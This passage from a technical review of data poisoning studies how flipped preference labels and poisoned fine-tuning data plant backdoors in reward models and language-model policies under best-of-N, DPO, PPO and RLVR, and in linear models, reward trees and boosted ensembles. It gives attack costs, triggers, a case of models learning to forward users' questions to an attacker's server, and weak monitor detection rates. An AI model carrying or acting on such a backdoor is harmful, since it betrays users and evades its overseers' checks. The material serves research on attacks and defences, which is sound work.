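Baumgärtner and colleagues trained their 11-billion-parameter policy by a simpler method called best-of-N. The policy generates 32 responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. The researchers ran this cycle three times.

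They had also poisoned the data used to fine-tune the policy. This data included 1,000 of the rewritten answers that mention the chosen name for HH-RLHF (2.3% of the data) and 2,000 for Stanford Human Preferences (5.1%). The policy was therefore trained on examples of the target behaviour before the reward model scored anything.

An attack counted as successful if mentions of the target name in the intended tone increased over the three rounds and reached at least 10% of prompts. Of the 24 combinations of name, tone and dataset, 18 succeeded. Ten of the 12 attacks that planted praise reached 95% or more. None of the attacks that planted criticism came close to that, and five ended at 3% or less. These figures describe the response that the poisoned reward model ranked highest, so they overstate how often the policy would produce such a mention if it wrote only one answer.

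The selection step helps explain why praise did so much better. In single contests with good honest answers on HH-RLHF, praise won 95% of the time and criticism 80%, but a response has to beat 31 others to enter the next round of training. If those contests were independent, a response with a 95% chance of winning each one would win all 31 about 20% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a response with an 80% chance. The true difference is smaller because the contests aren't independent (a response with a very high score beats all its rivals at once), but selection can still turn a moderate gap between two reward models into a large gap between two policies.

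Baumgärtner and colleagues found that, with one exception, an attack succeeded only if the reward model preferred the rewritten answer to the good one at least 82.8% of the time. Every attack succeeded when the policy produced the mention the attacker wanted in more than 5.3% of its responses before the first round. If mentions are spread evenly over the prompts, a batch of 32 responses has an 82% chance of containing at least one when the rate is 5.3%, and a 28% chance when it is 1%.

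They infer that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably need a name that the clean policy already mentions that often. This is an extrapolation, because every policy in these experiments started from poisoned fine-tuning data.

When a clean reward model ranked the poisoned policy's responses, it seldom picked the ones with the target name until most responses contained it. A developer who gets the fine-tuning data and the preference comparisons from separate sources could therefore block much of the attack. The most successful attacks would also be conspicuous, because the policy mentioned the name in almost every answer, even where it was irrelevant.

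### Does the separate reward model act as a barrier?

Pathmanathan and colleagues planted a backdoor through DPO with about 212 comparisons, a tenth as many as PPO had needed. In the 2025 version of their paper, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), they suspect that RLHF's two stages protect it from poisoning, and that DPO loses this protection by removing the reward model.

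Their own results offer only limited support. The table gives GPT-4's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how harmful Llama 2 7B's answers were when the trigger was present. "Chosen" comparisons are those where the implied scores from a cleanly trained model differ most.

| Poisoned comparisons | Two passes, random and chosen | Five passes, random and chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (about 43) | 1.99 and 1.79 | 2.30 and 2.28 |
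| 0.5% (about 212) | 1.99 and 2.09 | 2.26 and 3.42 |
| 1% (about 425) | 1.98 and 2.50 | 2.20 and 3.46 |
| 4% (about 1,700) | 2.45 and 4.18 | 3.43 and 4.24 |
| 5% (about 2,130) | 2.93 and 3.98 | 2.93 and 4.32 |

The attack with 212 comparisons needed careful selection and several passes over the data, and it had hardly any effect after two passes. With randomly selected comparisons, the attack on DPO needed a poisoning rate of about 4%, close to the 5% at which random poisoning survived a single pass of PPO training. The tenfold difference in the headline figures therefore combines the effects of the training method, the choice of comparisons and the length of training.

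Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that a smaller β made the attack stronger, as the drift formula predicts.

Sanderson and colleagues provide a better test, because they attacked both DPO and RLHF with the same models, preference data and trigger, an ordinary sentence asking for an honest answer. On a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, poisoning 2% of the comparisons (roughly 850) was enough for the attack on DPO to succeed 100% of the time. Poisoning 5% (roughly 2,130) had no meaningful effect when the comparisons were used to train a reward model and the policy was trained with PPO, so there does seem to be a barrier in RLHF.

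In their next experiment, they fine-tuned the policy before preference training on 24,500 example answers, 4,500 of which were refusals of harmful requests. Replacing 2% of those refusals (90 examples) with harmful answers to triggered prompts made the PPO attack succeed. Even 0.5%, or about 23 examples, could produce a similarly high success rate. This suggests that the difficulty was getting the policy to write harmful answers, which the poisoned reward model would already have rewarded. DPO avoids this problem because each comparison contains the text of the harmful answer, so the policy can learn from it without having to produce it first.

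The poisoned examples weren't enough by themselves either. Using 90 of them gave a success rate above 90% before preference training, but clean DPO or clean PPO then reduced that rate to nearly zero in every model tested. Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean training deactivates such a backdoor without removing it, and they warn that testing each stage separately would make both attackers look harmless.

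These results are hard to reconcile with Rando and Tramèr's report that their attack works without poisoning the policy's fine-tuning data, which they also poisoned in their main experiments. One possible reason is that the policies were first fine-tuned on different data. Training on thousands of refusals would make a policy very unlikely to write a harmful answer by chance. Rando and Tramèr instead fine-tuned theirs on the preferred responses in a dataset of conversations, which probably left it less likely to refuse.

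DPO can learn a poisoned preference without making the attacker's response more likely, because its loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other. For example, if training halves the probability of the attacker's response but makes the other response 100 times less likely, the implied score gap rises by β ln 50 and the loss falls. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* suggests this may be why its models learned the planted preferences but the attack had only limited success on new prompts.

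The separate reward model is a barrier to the attacker mainly because the policy is then trained by reinforcement learning, which can strengthen only what the policy already does. An attacker can get around this limit by poisoning an earlier stage of training, choosing a behaviour that the policy already shows, or writing prompts that draw out the target behaviour.

### Backdoors that need no false labels

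Two 2026 studies of reinforcement learning with an uncorrupted reward show that policy training is not a general safeguard against backdoors. Neither study poisons preference labels, so they don't measure how many flipped comparisons would have the same effect.

In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) attacked training on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program checks each answer and awards the reward. The attacker adds prompts that pair an ordinary question with a harmful request. Each prompt begins with a long set of rules, which serves as the trigger. Under these rules, the model draws a random number and then either answers both parts or refuses and stops. The checker scores only the answer to the ordinary question, so complying with the harmful request can earn the reward, while refusing earns nothing.

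Adding 200 poisoned prompts to 8,000 mathematics questions raised the share of harmful answers to triggered requests from 9.0% to 75.7% in Llama 3 8B and from 13.9% to 67.1% in Qwen2.5 7B. Without the trigger, the models were about as safe as after clean training. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned prompts and hardly at all on the size of the clean dataset.

Their choice of prompts shows again how much the policy's starting behaviour matters. They kept only prompts to which other models sometimes gave a response that was both harmful and correct. Without that check, success on one set of harmful requests fell from 59.0% to 9.3%, compared with 2.0% for the original model. When they compared training methods using 50 to 200 poisoned examples, they found RLHF the hardest to backdoor, which agrees with Rando and Tramèr's finding that 212 comparisons failed to backdoor their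 policies. The long trigger is a drawback for the attacker because it is easier to spot than a single word.

Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, showed that clean reinforcement learning can revive a backdoor that almost never appears beforehand. They fine-tuned models on data with some poisoned examples, in which the model forwards the user's question to a server that the attacker controls. After fine-tuning, the models forwarded the question in at most 0.2% of cases. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on clean data with an unaltered reward. The server returned correct answers, so forwarding a question earned more reward than trying to answer it, and the models learned to forward 40–98% of their training questions. On new kinds of questions, they forwarded 13–30%.

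In one run, Qwen3-8B forwarded no questions for the first 144 steps but was forwarding nearly every question by step 300. In another version, 30 poisoned examples were enough to make Qwen3-8B forward questions only when a trigger was present, and nine were enough for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The reward explains why this result differs from that of Sanderson and colleagues. Their clean reward model penalised harmful answers, so training suppressed the backdoor, whereas the server's answers earned extra reward, so training spread the behaviour. Lai and colleagues say that reinforcement learning would not amplify a behaviour unrelated to the reward. The earlier fine-tuning must also plant the behaviour strongly enough. After fine-tuning with a lower dose of poison, 600 steps of reinforcement learning failed to bring it out. If the reward does not already favour a planted behaviour, an attacker with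 access to preference labels could try to make the reward model favour it, much as the combined attack on PPO did.

Clean training that has little to do with the planted behaviour may leave some of it in place. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a model learned a hidden behaviour from poisoned examples of reasoning, and DPO on 10,000 mathematical comparisons reduced the attack's success rate but left it above 50%. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tracked a much weaker backdoor in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The backdoor's average success rate was 8.7% both before and after DPO, and 4.8% after reinforcement learning.

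A developer who tests a model only before reinforcement learning could miss a backdoor like the one Lai and colleagues planted. Reading the model's responses during training might reveal it, but the automated checks that Lai and colleagues tried worked poorly. A standard safety filter flagged 13 of 409 responses from the Claude Haiku run, none of which involved the attacker's server. A language model instructed to look for unauthorised actions flagged 22 responses and was right about one, a precision of 4.5%. That figure doesn't show how many calls to the server it missed. Lai and colleagues expect that a person looking specifically for unusual tool use would probably have caught the calls.

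## Flipped labels in linear models and decision trees

A neural reward model's score for one kind of outcome can change while nearly all its other scores stay the same. Such isolated changes are harder to make in linear models and small decision trees, which might make it harder to plant a targeted error in them.

### A linear and a neural reward model on the same data

Wu and colleagues trained a linear and a neural reward model on their product comparisons. Both models took the same input, a list of numbers that the language model BERT produced from each customer's comment. On clean data, the linear model ordered 91.5% of the test comparisons correctly and the neural network 92.3%. The best attack on the linear model had to flip 10% of the labels (450) to make the target outscore every other outcome. That was twice as many flips as an attack on the neural network needed. Again, clean accuracy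 barely fell.

Training accuracy suggests a reason. The linear model fitted only 92.3% of its training labels, while the neural network fitted all of them and so could fit false ones too. A linear model uses the same weights to score the target and every other comment, so the flipped labels have to outweigh unflipped comparisons about quite different products.

The factor of two is a rough measure, because it comes from one dataset and Wu and colleagues tried no budget above 10%. On the linear model, the gradient attack did somewhat better than ranking by distance, the reverse of the result for the network. Neither attack is guaranteed to find the smallest set of flips. The methods of Yang and colleagues and Kusaka and colleagues cover linear models on fixed features, so an attacker who used them might need fewer than 450 flips.

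The result for the linear model and Kusaka and colleagues' theorem that extra features can only make an attack harder appear to conflict only because the attackers have different goals. Kusaka's attacker wants to produce one particular reward, so each extra feature adds a constraint. Wu's attacker accepts any reward that ranks the target first, and extra features give it more ways to achieve that.

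Suppose 1,000 comparisons differ only in whether the response contains a link, and people preferred the version without one 800 times. The dataset also includes the 20 supplement comparisons, in which people preferred the response without the supplement 16 times. The attacker wants a response with both a link and the supplement to outscore one with neither. If the model's only feature is the link, the attacker needs 301 flips to make its weight positive. If the model has both features, 13 flips among the supplement comparisons are enough, because the two weights then sum to −1.39 + ln(17/3) = +0.35.

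Now suppose the attacker needs a reward that slightly favours links and gives the supplement zero weight. The smaller model still takes 301 flips, but the larger one takes 307 because the attacker also has to raise the supplement's weight to zero. Each result is therefore correct for the attacker it assumes. The theorem doesn't apply to Wu's network for either attacker, because it assumes fixed features and a neural network learns its own.

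### How a reward tree is built

A decision tree sorts outcomes into leaves through a series of yes-or-no tests on their features, and a reward tree gives everything in a leaf the same score. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) proposed learning reward trees from comparisons, and *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) refined the method. The outcomes in the later paper are trajectories, step-by-step records of a simulated aircraft's flight. The tree scores each step, and a trajectory's total score is the sum of its step scores.

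The method has four stages:

1. Estimate a value $g_i$ for each whole trajectory by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the labels. This stage ignores the features.
2. Divide each trajectory's value equally among its $T_i$ steps, and score each leaf by the average over the steps that fall in it.
3. Grow the tree. Try every possible split of every leaf and add the one that most reduces the number of comparisons the tree gets wrong. Stop when no single split helps or the tree reaches a size limit.
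4. Prune the tree. Remove splits one at a time back to the root, and keep the version with the lowest total of wrong comparisons plus α times the number of leaves.

If trajectory $i$ spends $n_{il}$ of its steps in leaf $l$, and the leaf contains $n_l$ steps altogether, the leaf's score is

$$r_l = \sum_i \frac{n_{il}}{n_l}\,\frac{g_i}{T_i}$$

Bewley and colleagues tested the method on three flying tasks, with 1,000 comparisons of 200 trajectories in each. A known reward function, rather than people, supplied the labels. The trees had around 20 leaves. Agents with reward trees typically fell short of an agent with the true reward by 12%, 4% and 5% of the gap between that agent and one acting at random. With neural reward models, the shortfalls were 0%, −3% and 1.4%, the negative figure meaning that the agent did slightly better than with the true reward.

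### The supplement example in a tree

Suppose a leaf contains all 40 responses from the supplement comparisons and no others. Each response counts as a single step and appears in only one comparison. By symmetry, the first stage gives every winner the same value, say +1, and every loser −1.

Until the tree splits this leaf, both responses in each pair get the same score. Bewley and colleagues count a tie as an error, so the tree gets all 20 comparisons wrong. A split on the supplement puts the responses that recommend it in one leaf, with an average of (4 − 16)/20 = −0.6, and the others in a second leaf, with an average of +0.6. The tree then matches 16 of the 20 labels. The table shows what happens as an attacker flips labels from "against" to "for".

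| Flips | Labels for and against | Score of the supplement leaf | Labels the split gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 and 16 | −0.6 | 16 |
| 3 | 7 and 13 | −0.3 | 13 |
| 6 | 10 and 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 11 and 9 | +0.1 | 11 |
| 12 | 16 and 4 | +0.6 | 16 |
| 15 | 19 and 1 | +0.9 | 19 |

As in the linear model, seven flips reverse the tree's rule, and twelve reverse it fully, so that the tree favors the supplement as strongly as it disfavored it before the attack. After twelve flips, the split is also exactly as useful for fitting the labels as it was before.

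Pruning therefore can't separate the two rules. It keeps a split that fixes more than α comparisons, so any α below 16 keeps both the honest rule and the planted one, and any α above 16 removes both. Pruning does help against a minimal attack, because an α between 11 and 16 would remove the rule that seven flips create and would have kept the honest one. An attacker can get around this by flipping a few more labels. After 15 flips, some values of α keep the planted rule but would have removed the honest one.

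The limit on the tree's size may matter more. The training algorithm adds the most useful splits first, so a split that fixes only 16 of 10,000 comparisons would come late, and a tree limited to 20 leaves might never include it. In that case, the attacker can't plant the error with twelve flipped labels, but the tree also doesn't capture what people actually think of the supplement.

### Why tolerance of random errors says little about chosen flips

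Bewley and colleagues tested how well reward trees tolerate wrong labels. Neither the trees nor the neural networks did much worse until about 20% of the labels were wrong. As the error rate rose, the gap between trees and networks narrowed in the performance of the trained agent, but not in how well the learned reward ranked trajectories.

These errors were random and mild. The simulated judge picked the worse trajectory with probability $1/(1+e^{\Delta/\tau})$, where Δ is the difference between the true totals and τ is a temperature that sets the error rate. With τ = 2, the judge is wrong 38% of the time when the totals differ by 1, but only 0.7% of the time when they differ by 10. Most of the wrong labels therefore fall on pairs with similar totals, where they do the least harm.

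One of the learned trees shows how different an attack could be if the attacker chose which labels to flip. In a task where one aircraft had to chase another, the true reward was strongly negative below a minimum altitude, and the tree learned to give low scores there. The low-altitude leaf contained 30 steps from four trajectories. In 49 comparisons, one trajectory entered this leaf and the other visited the neighbouring leaf instead, and all 49 labels favoured the trajectory that stayed out of the low-altitude leaf.

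If 20% of labels were flipped at random, about 10 of these 49 would be wrong, and the 39 correct ones would still outnumber them. An attacker could reverse all 49 by flipping 4.9% of the dataset, about a quarter of the error rate that the trees tolerated. That might not be enough to make low flight look good, because the four trajectories also appeared in other comparisons, but all of the most direct evidence would then contradict the correct rule.

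Another leaf in the same tree had even less data, a single step from one trajectory. It got a high score because that trajectory was the eighth best overall, although the aircraft was far from its target at that step. The average trajectory appears in only ten comparisons, so a few flipped labels could change such a leaf's score considerably.

Experiments on classifiers, which assign a category to each item, also show that models can tolerate many flipped labels overall but be badly damaged by a few targeted ones. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) flipped up to 20% of the labels on images of handwritten digits. Logistic regression, a linear method, lost 7 percentage points of accuracy, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost less than one. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) relabelled 48 trucks as cars, 0.5% of the training data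 for a classifier of vehicle sounds. The classifier then mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars, which it had almost never done before, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

Trucks made up only about 3% of the data, so misclassifying all of them could lower accuracy by at most about 3 points. But if the clean classifier had recognised most trucks, accuracy should have fallen by nearly that much. The clean classifier probably already misclassified many of them, though not as cars, which makes the attack look a little stealthier than it would against a better classifier.

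### Timber, an attack designed for trees

*Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) introduced the first white-box poisoning attack designed for decision trees. The attack flips labels in classification trees, where each label belongs to one item instead of a pair. It aims to lower overall accuracy rather than plant a targeted error. The gradient methods that work on neural networks don't work here because a tree's structure changes in discrete steps.

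An attacker could instead search greedily by flipping each label in turn, retraining the tree, measuring the damage and undoing the flip. The attacker then keeps the most damaging flip and repeats the search to choose the next one. With 5,000 items and a limit of 500 flips, this can require training 2.5 million trees. Timber finds equally damaging flips with less work by retraining only the part of the tree that a flip could affect.

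To find that part, Timber uses how a tree chooses its splits. The tree picks the split with the highest information gain, a measure of how well the split separates the two classes. The gain depends only on how many items of each class fall on each side, so only four kinds of flip are possible at any split, one for each combination of class and side. In an example from Calzavara and colleagues, the best split has a gain of 0.16, and the four kinds of flip would change it to 0.05, 0.44, 0.31 or 0.07. Timber calculates the same figures for the rival splits. If flipping an item's label would not give any rival a higher gain than the current split, the item is "stable" at that point in the tree.

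To test a flip, Timber follows the flipped item down from the root to the first split that isn't stable under the flip, then retrains the tree from there. In one example with 1,000 items, it retrains on 400. A faster version starts with the flips that take the least computation to test and accepts the first one that does any damage.

The method also shows that deeper splits in a tree are easier to change than those near the root. A split near the root depends on a large part of the data, so one flipped label seldom changes it, while a deeper split depends on fewer items. Changing a deeper split suits an attacker who wants to affect only a few predictions.

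Calzavara and colleagues tested random forests of 7 to 15 trees, but not single trees. With up to 10% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell from 99% to 86% on a wine dataset, from 94% to 81% on spam, and from 96% to 71% on breast cancer. A single tree would probably do worse, since it has no other trees to outvote its mistakes. On the largest dataset, Timber finished in 1 hour 41 minutes, while the plain greedy search had not finished after ten hours.

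Timber's shortcut would not work directly on a reward tree, because flipping one comparison changes the estimated values of two whole trajectories, each of which may pass through several leaves, and of other trajectories that people compared with those two. But an attacker may not need the shortcut when the dataset is small. With 1,000 comparisons, a plain greedy search for 50 flips would require building about 50,000 trees, which would take 14 hours at one second per tree. The only change needed would be to measure the target's score instead of the loss of accuracy. Nobody appears to have published this attack or any other direct attack on reward trees.

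### Proving that a prediction can't change

A defender would like a certificate, which is a proof that no attack below a given size could have changed a prediction. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) presents Antidote, a program that produces such proofs for classification trees. It checks whether a tree would still give an item the same label if it were trained without up to $n$ items that an attacker may have added to the training set.

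Their introductory example has 13 numbers, each labelled white or black. The best split is at 10, with seven white numbers and two black ones below it and four black ones above, so the tree classifies 5 as white. To check whether two planted items could be responsible for that result, one could remove every possible set of up to two items and retrain each time, which takes 92 trees. With 1,000 items and up to 10 planted ones, it would take about 10²³ trees.

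Antidote avoids this by calculating with ranges:

1. For every possible split, work out the best and worst score it could have after the removal of any $n$ items. Keep each split that could turn out to be the best.
2. Follow the item in question through the splits that remain, and keep only the training items that go the same way.
3. Repeat until the tree reaches its full depth, then work out the lowest and highest share that each class could have among the items left. If the lowest share for one class is above the highest share for every other, the prediction is safe.

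In the example, the split at 10 remains the best whichever two items are removed. The share of white items in the branch that contains 5 is between 5/7 and 1, so the tree still classifies 5 as white. The ranges can include combinations of values that could never occur together, so Antidote sometimes fails to prove that a safe prediction is safe, though it never certifies an unsafe one.

Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on images of handwritten ones and sevens, with 13,007 training images. For a 97.6% accurate tree with two levels of questions, it certified 38 of 100 test images against 64 planted training images (0.5%), and at least one against 192. Deeper trees were harder to certify, and on a black-and-white version of the images, the average time rose from 0.3 seconds for one level to 933 seconds for four. Vos, Vos and colleagues (2023) point out in *Differentially-Private Decision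 Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* that four planted items were often enough to reduce the guaranteed accuracy of a four-level tree to zero.

These proofs cover items that an attacker added. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) extended the method to flipped labels. A flip does more damage than a removal, as in the supplement example. If the split at 10 stays in place, the white majority of seven to two survives the removal of any four items but only two flips.

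The table gives the share of test predictions that Meyer and colleagues certified for three datasets. The trees had one level for the first two datasets and two levels for the third.

| Dataset | Training items | 0.1% flipped | 0.2% flipped | 0.4% flipped | 1% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug consumption | 1,262 | 94.5% | 94.5% | 92.1% | 7.1% |
| COMPAS, on reoffending | 4,629 | 71.5% | 47.8% | 20.6% | 3.0% |
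| Adult income | 32,561 | 72.9% | 70.2% | 34.8% | ran out of memory |

Meyer and colleagues say the figures for COMPAS are low because even the best split separates the classes poorly. The tree was only 64% accurate on this dataset. Certificates for preference data would probably be weak for the same reason, since people often disagree about which response is better.

An average can also hide a group with no protection. With 0.4% of the COMPAS labels flipped, the method certified 50.4% of the predictions for White women and none of those for Black people. Someone planning to cause a targeted error could look for such a group.

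Certificates become stronger if the developer knows which labels to distrust. When Meyer and colleagues assumed that only positive labels for Black people could be wrong, the certified share for COMPAS at 1% rose from 3.0% to 24.2%. A developer who knew that any false comparisons came from one group of annotators could narrow the assumption similarly.

But a certificate shows only that a result is stable, as Meyer and colleagues acknowledge, and a stable result can be wrong. In the supplement example, up to five flips leave the honest rule in place, so a developer could certify it against attacks of that size. After an attacker has flipped twelve labels, the vote is 16 to 4 for the planted rule, and the developer could certify that rule against five flips just as easily. The proof would be valid, but the developer would be wrong to assume that at most five labels were false.

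*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) replaces ranges with an exact count of the flips needed. When a prediction depends on a weighted sum of the training labels, one part of the method calculates how much each possible flip would reduce the winning class's lead, then adds up these reductions from largest to smallest until the lead is gone. The same calculation works for the supplement split if the tree's structure stays fixed. The leaf without the supplement leads by 1.2 and each flip reduces that by 0.2, so six flips produce a tie and the seventh reverses the order.

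Vos and colleagues obtain guarantees by adding randomness to training. Their trees satisfy differential privacy, so changing one training item can multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. A smaller ε requires more randomness. With ε = 0.1, twelve flips can make a wrong rule at most $e^{1.2} \approx 3.3$ times as likely. In a test on handwritten zeros and ones, trees with a small ε resisted a backdoor.

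The randomness does the most harm where there are few labels. The method labels a leaf by considering the two possible labels in random order and using the first one it accepts. It always accepts the label with more votes, and accepts the other with probability $e^{-\varepsilon k/2}$, where $k$ is the difference in votes. With ε = 0.1, the honest supplement vote of 16 to 4 would give the leaf the wrong label 27% of the time, even without an attack.

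## Flipped labels in boosted ensembles

A small tree may have too few splits to use a rare feature, and an attacker then can't use that feature to plant an error. Boosting removes much of this protection. It adds up the scores of many small trees, each fitted to what the earlier ones got wrong, so a few hundred trees may well include one that splits on a feature found in only 20 of 10,000 comparisons. Boosting also treats a flipped label that contradicts the rest of the data as an error for the next tree to fix.

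### RankBoost

RankBoost, which Freund, Iyer and colleagues (2003) introduced in *An Efficient Boosting Algorithm for Combining Preferences*, learns directly from comparisons. They used it to combine web search strategies and recommend films. In its simplest form, each tree has a single split, such as whether a response is longer than 200 words. The algorithm works in rounds:

1. Give every comparison the same weight.
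2. Find a split that does well at ordering the weighted comparisons.
3. Add up the weight of the comparisons it orders correctly, $W_r$, and incorrectly, $W_w$. Add the split to the model with a score of $\alpha = \tfrac12\ln(W_r/W_w)$.
4. Multiply the weight of each correctly ordered comparison by $e^{-\alpha}$ and of each incorrectly ordered one by $e^{\alpha}$. Rescale the weights to sum to one and return to step 2.

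In the supplement example, a split that favours responses without the supplement orders 16 comparisons correctly and 4 incorrectly, so α = ½ ln 4 = 0.69. Boosting then halves the weights of the 16 and doubles those of the 4. This gives both groups the same total weight, so using the split again would add nothing. If an attacker flips seven labels, α becomes negative, and twelve flips make it −0.69. The counts are the same for the linear model and the single tree.

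The more useful a split is, the earlier it enters the model. Freund and colleagues prove that each round multiplies an upper bound on the share of misordered comparisons by $Z = W_0 + 2\sqrt{W_rW_w}$, where $W_0$ is the weight of the comparisons that the split leaves tied. A split on length that orders 3,000 comparisons correctly and 2,000 incorrectly has a $Z$ of 0.990. The honest supplement split has a $Z$ of 0.9996, so it comes later. The planted split's $Z$ is also 0.9996 after twelve flips, but 0.99999 after only seven. Much like pruning a single tree, stopping after fewer rounds could therefore block the seven-flip attack but not the twelve-flip one.

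### Gradient boosting on the Bradley–Terry loss

Gradient boosting can use the same loss as a neural reward model. In each round, the algorithm calculates a push of $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$ for every comparison, up for the winner and down for the loser. It then fits a small tree to these pushes and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the scores.

All the scores start at zero, so every push in the first round is 0.5. Among the responses with the supplement, 4 are pushed up and 16 down, so the average push is −0.3. If the algorithm adds a tenth of this, their score becomes −0.03, and the score of the responses without the supplement becomes +0.03. Further rounds widen the gap towards 1.39. With twelve labels flipped, the first round already moves the scores in the attacker's direction, so stopping early would weaken the planted preference but not reverse it.

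A developer can also use ordinary classification software. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proposes treating each response as a separate example labelled "won" or "lost", training a classifier such as a tree, and using its log-odds as the reward. In the supplement example, this gives log-odds of −1.39 with the supplement and +1.39 without it. The gap is twice as large as under Bradley–Terry, but reversing the order still takes seven flips.

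### How much a contradictory label weighs

RankBoost minimises an exponential loss, $e^{-m}$, where the margin $m$ is the score gap in favour of the response that the label marks as better. The margin is negative when the model scores the other response higher. The Bradley–Terry loss is logistic, $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. The steepness of the loss at a comparison's margin determines that comparison's weight in the next round. The table also includes the sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^{m})$, which some noise-resistant methods use.

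| Margin | Exponential weight | Logistic weight | Sigmoid weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| +2 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| −2 | 7.4 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| −4 | 55 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

A comparison with a margin of −2 has about 55 times the weight of one with a margin of +2 under exponential loss, but only about 7 times under logistic loss. Suppose a model orders 100 comparisons correctly, each by a margin of 2, and an attacker then flips one label. That comparison has 36% of the total weight under exponential loss and 7% under logistic loss. With two flips, the shares are 53% and 13%.

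The extra weight doesn't always reduce the number of flips an attacker needs. If a split isolates the relevant comparisons, both losses fit the majority label, so the supplement example takes seven flips with either loss. The weights matter more when the model can't fit all the comparisons separately and must trade off errors between them.

### A theorem about random noise

*Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) shows how badly such a compromise can turn out. The result covers losses, including the exponential and logistic, that are convex and smooth, never rise as the margin grows, slope downward at zero, and approach zero for large margins. For any such loss and any rate of random flips between zero and one half, the paper constructs a dataset that a weighted sum of two features can classify perfectly, but on which a booster trained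 with the flips gets half the examples wrong.

Their result is about classification, but it also applies to a linear reward if we treat each example's features as the differences in features between two outcomes. The table shows an example with four comparisons, each repeated ten times, with one label in ten flipped. For each comparison, it gives the differences in features between the better outcome and the worse one, and the reward gap that results from minimising the logistic loss.

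| Comparison | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | +2.45 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.10 | +0.98 |
| C and D | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.14 |

Feature 1 alone could order all four comparisons correctly. But its weight would have to be 110 to give B, C and D the gap of 2.2 that matches a nine-to-one vote, and the model would then be wrong by 110 on the flipped copy of A. Training keeps the weight near 2.45 and uses feature 2 to fit B, which makes the model get comparisons C and D backwards.

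The flipped copy of A causes most of the error. If an attacker flips only that one label out of 40, the gap for C and D is −0.19, although no label on C or D is flipped. In a model like this, an attacker can introduce an error without changing any comparison that involves the target, and a reviewer who checked only those comparisons would find nothing wrong.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and the dataset has to be tailored to the rate of flips. With the feature values above, the failure under random flips disappears when fewer than about 2.3% of the labels are flipped. Long and Servedio also tested a less finely tuned version with 21 yes-or-no features, 4,000 examples and 10% random flips. Average training error after 100 rounds was 33% for AdaBoost, the classifier on which RankBoost is based, and 30% for LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss. A simple majority vote of the features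 would have matched every label except the flipped ones. This version was also designed to make boosting fail, so it doesn't show how often boosting fails on real data.

### Do early stopping, trees or other losses help?

Long and Servedio prove that stopping after a fixed number of rounds doesn't solve the problem in general. They rotate the dataset so that the first round already produces the bad solution. Using different data, they prove a similar result for boosters with a fixed limit on the total size of the weights. This second result is less informative about noise, because the same calculation shows that such a booster fails on those data even with clean labels. They leave open whether a limit adapted to the data could work, though they doubt it.

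*What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) attributes boosting's failure on Long and Servedio's data to the linear model rather than the loss. The paper proves that a decision tree grown by boosting classifies the same data correctly at any rate of random flips below one half. Random flips shrink the majority in a leaf without reversing it. The proof also covers alternating decision trees, which add up scores from several branches. Long and Servedio's theorem is therefore a poor guide to ensembles whose trees can separate the relevant outcomes. But the proof doesn't cover an attacker who concentrates the flips in one leaf.

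Long and Servedio point out that their theorem doesn't cover non-convex losses. They also note that boosters built as branching programs, in which different paths of questions can merge, can tolerate randomly flipped labels. *ITBoost* (2026) lists several newer boosting methods that limit or reduce the influence of examples the model keeps getting wrong. The sigmoid loss does this too, as its weights in the table show.

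Such a loss could make a targeted attack worse. After twelve flips in the supplement example, the four labels that contradict the model are honest, and the loss discounts them. Even seven flips, which leave 11 labels for the supplement and 9 against, could have a large effect. With those labels, the logistic loss is lowest at a gap of 0.20, but the sigmoid loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so only a penalty or a limit on rounds stops the gap from growing.

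In *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025) present RMBoost, which minimises the worst error rate over a range of distributions close to the training data. It keeps every margin between −½ and +½ so that no single example can dominate. The table shows error rates averaged over the eight classification datasets they tested it on.

| Method | Clean labels | 10% flipped at random | Rise in points |
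|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 18.3% | 22.3% | 3.9 |
| LogitBoost | 18.7% | 21.9% | 3.2 |
| XGBoost with a quadratic loss | 21.4% | 23.3% | 1.8 |
| RMBoost | 17.9% | 19.7% | 1.8 |

AdaBoost lost only slightly more accuracy than LogitBoost, so the difference in their weights mattered much less on these data than one would expect from the ratio of 55 to 7. Mazuelas and Álvarez also flipped the labels of the examples with the largest margins. On a credit dataset, this reduced AdaBoost's accuracy more than random flips did, while RMBoost's accuracy fell only mildly. RMBoost's guarantee also covers deliberately chosen flips, but it limits only the rise in overall error. The twelve-flip attack raises overall error by only 0.12 points, so the guarantee can't rule it out.

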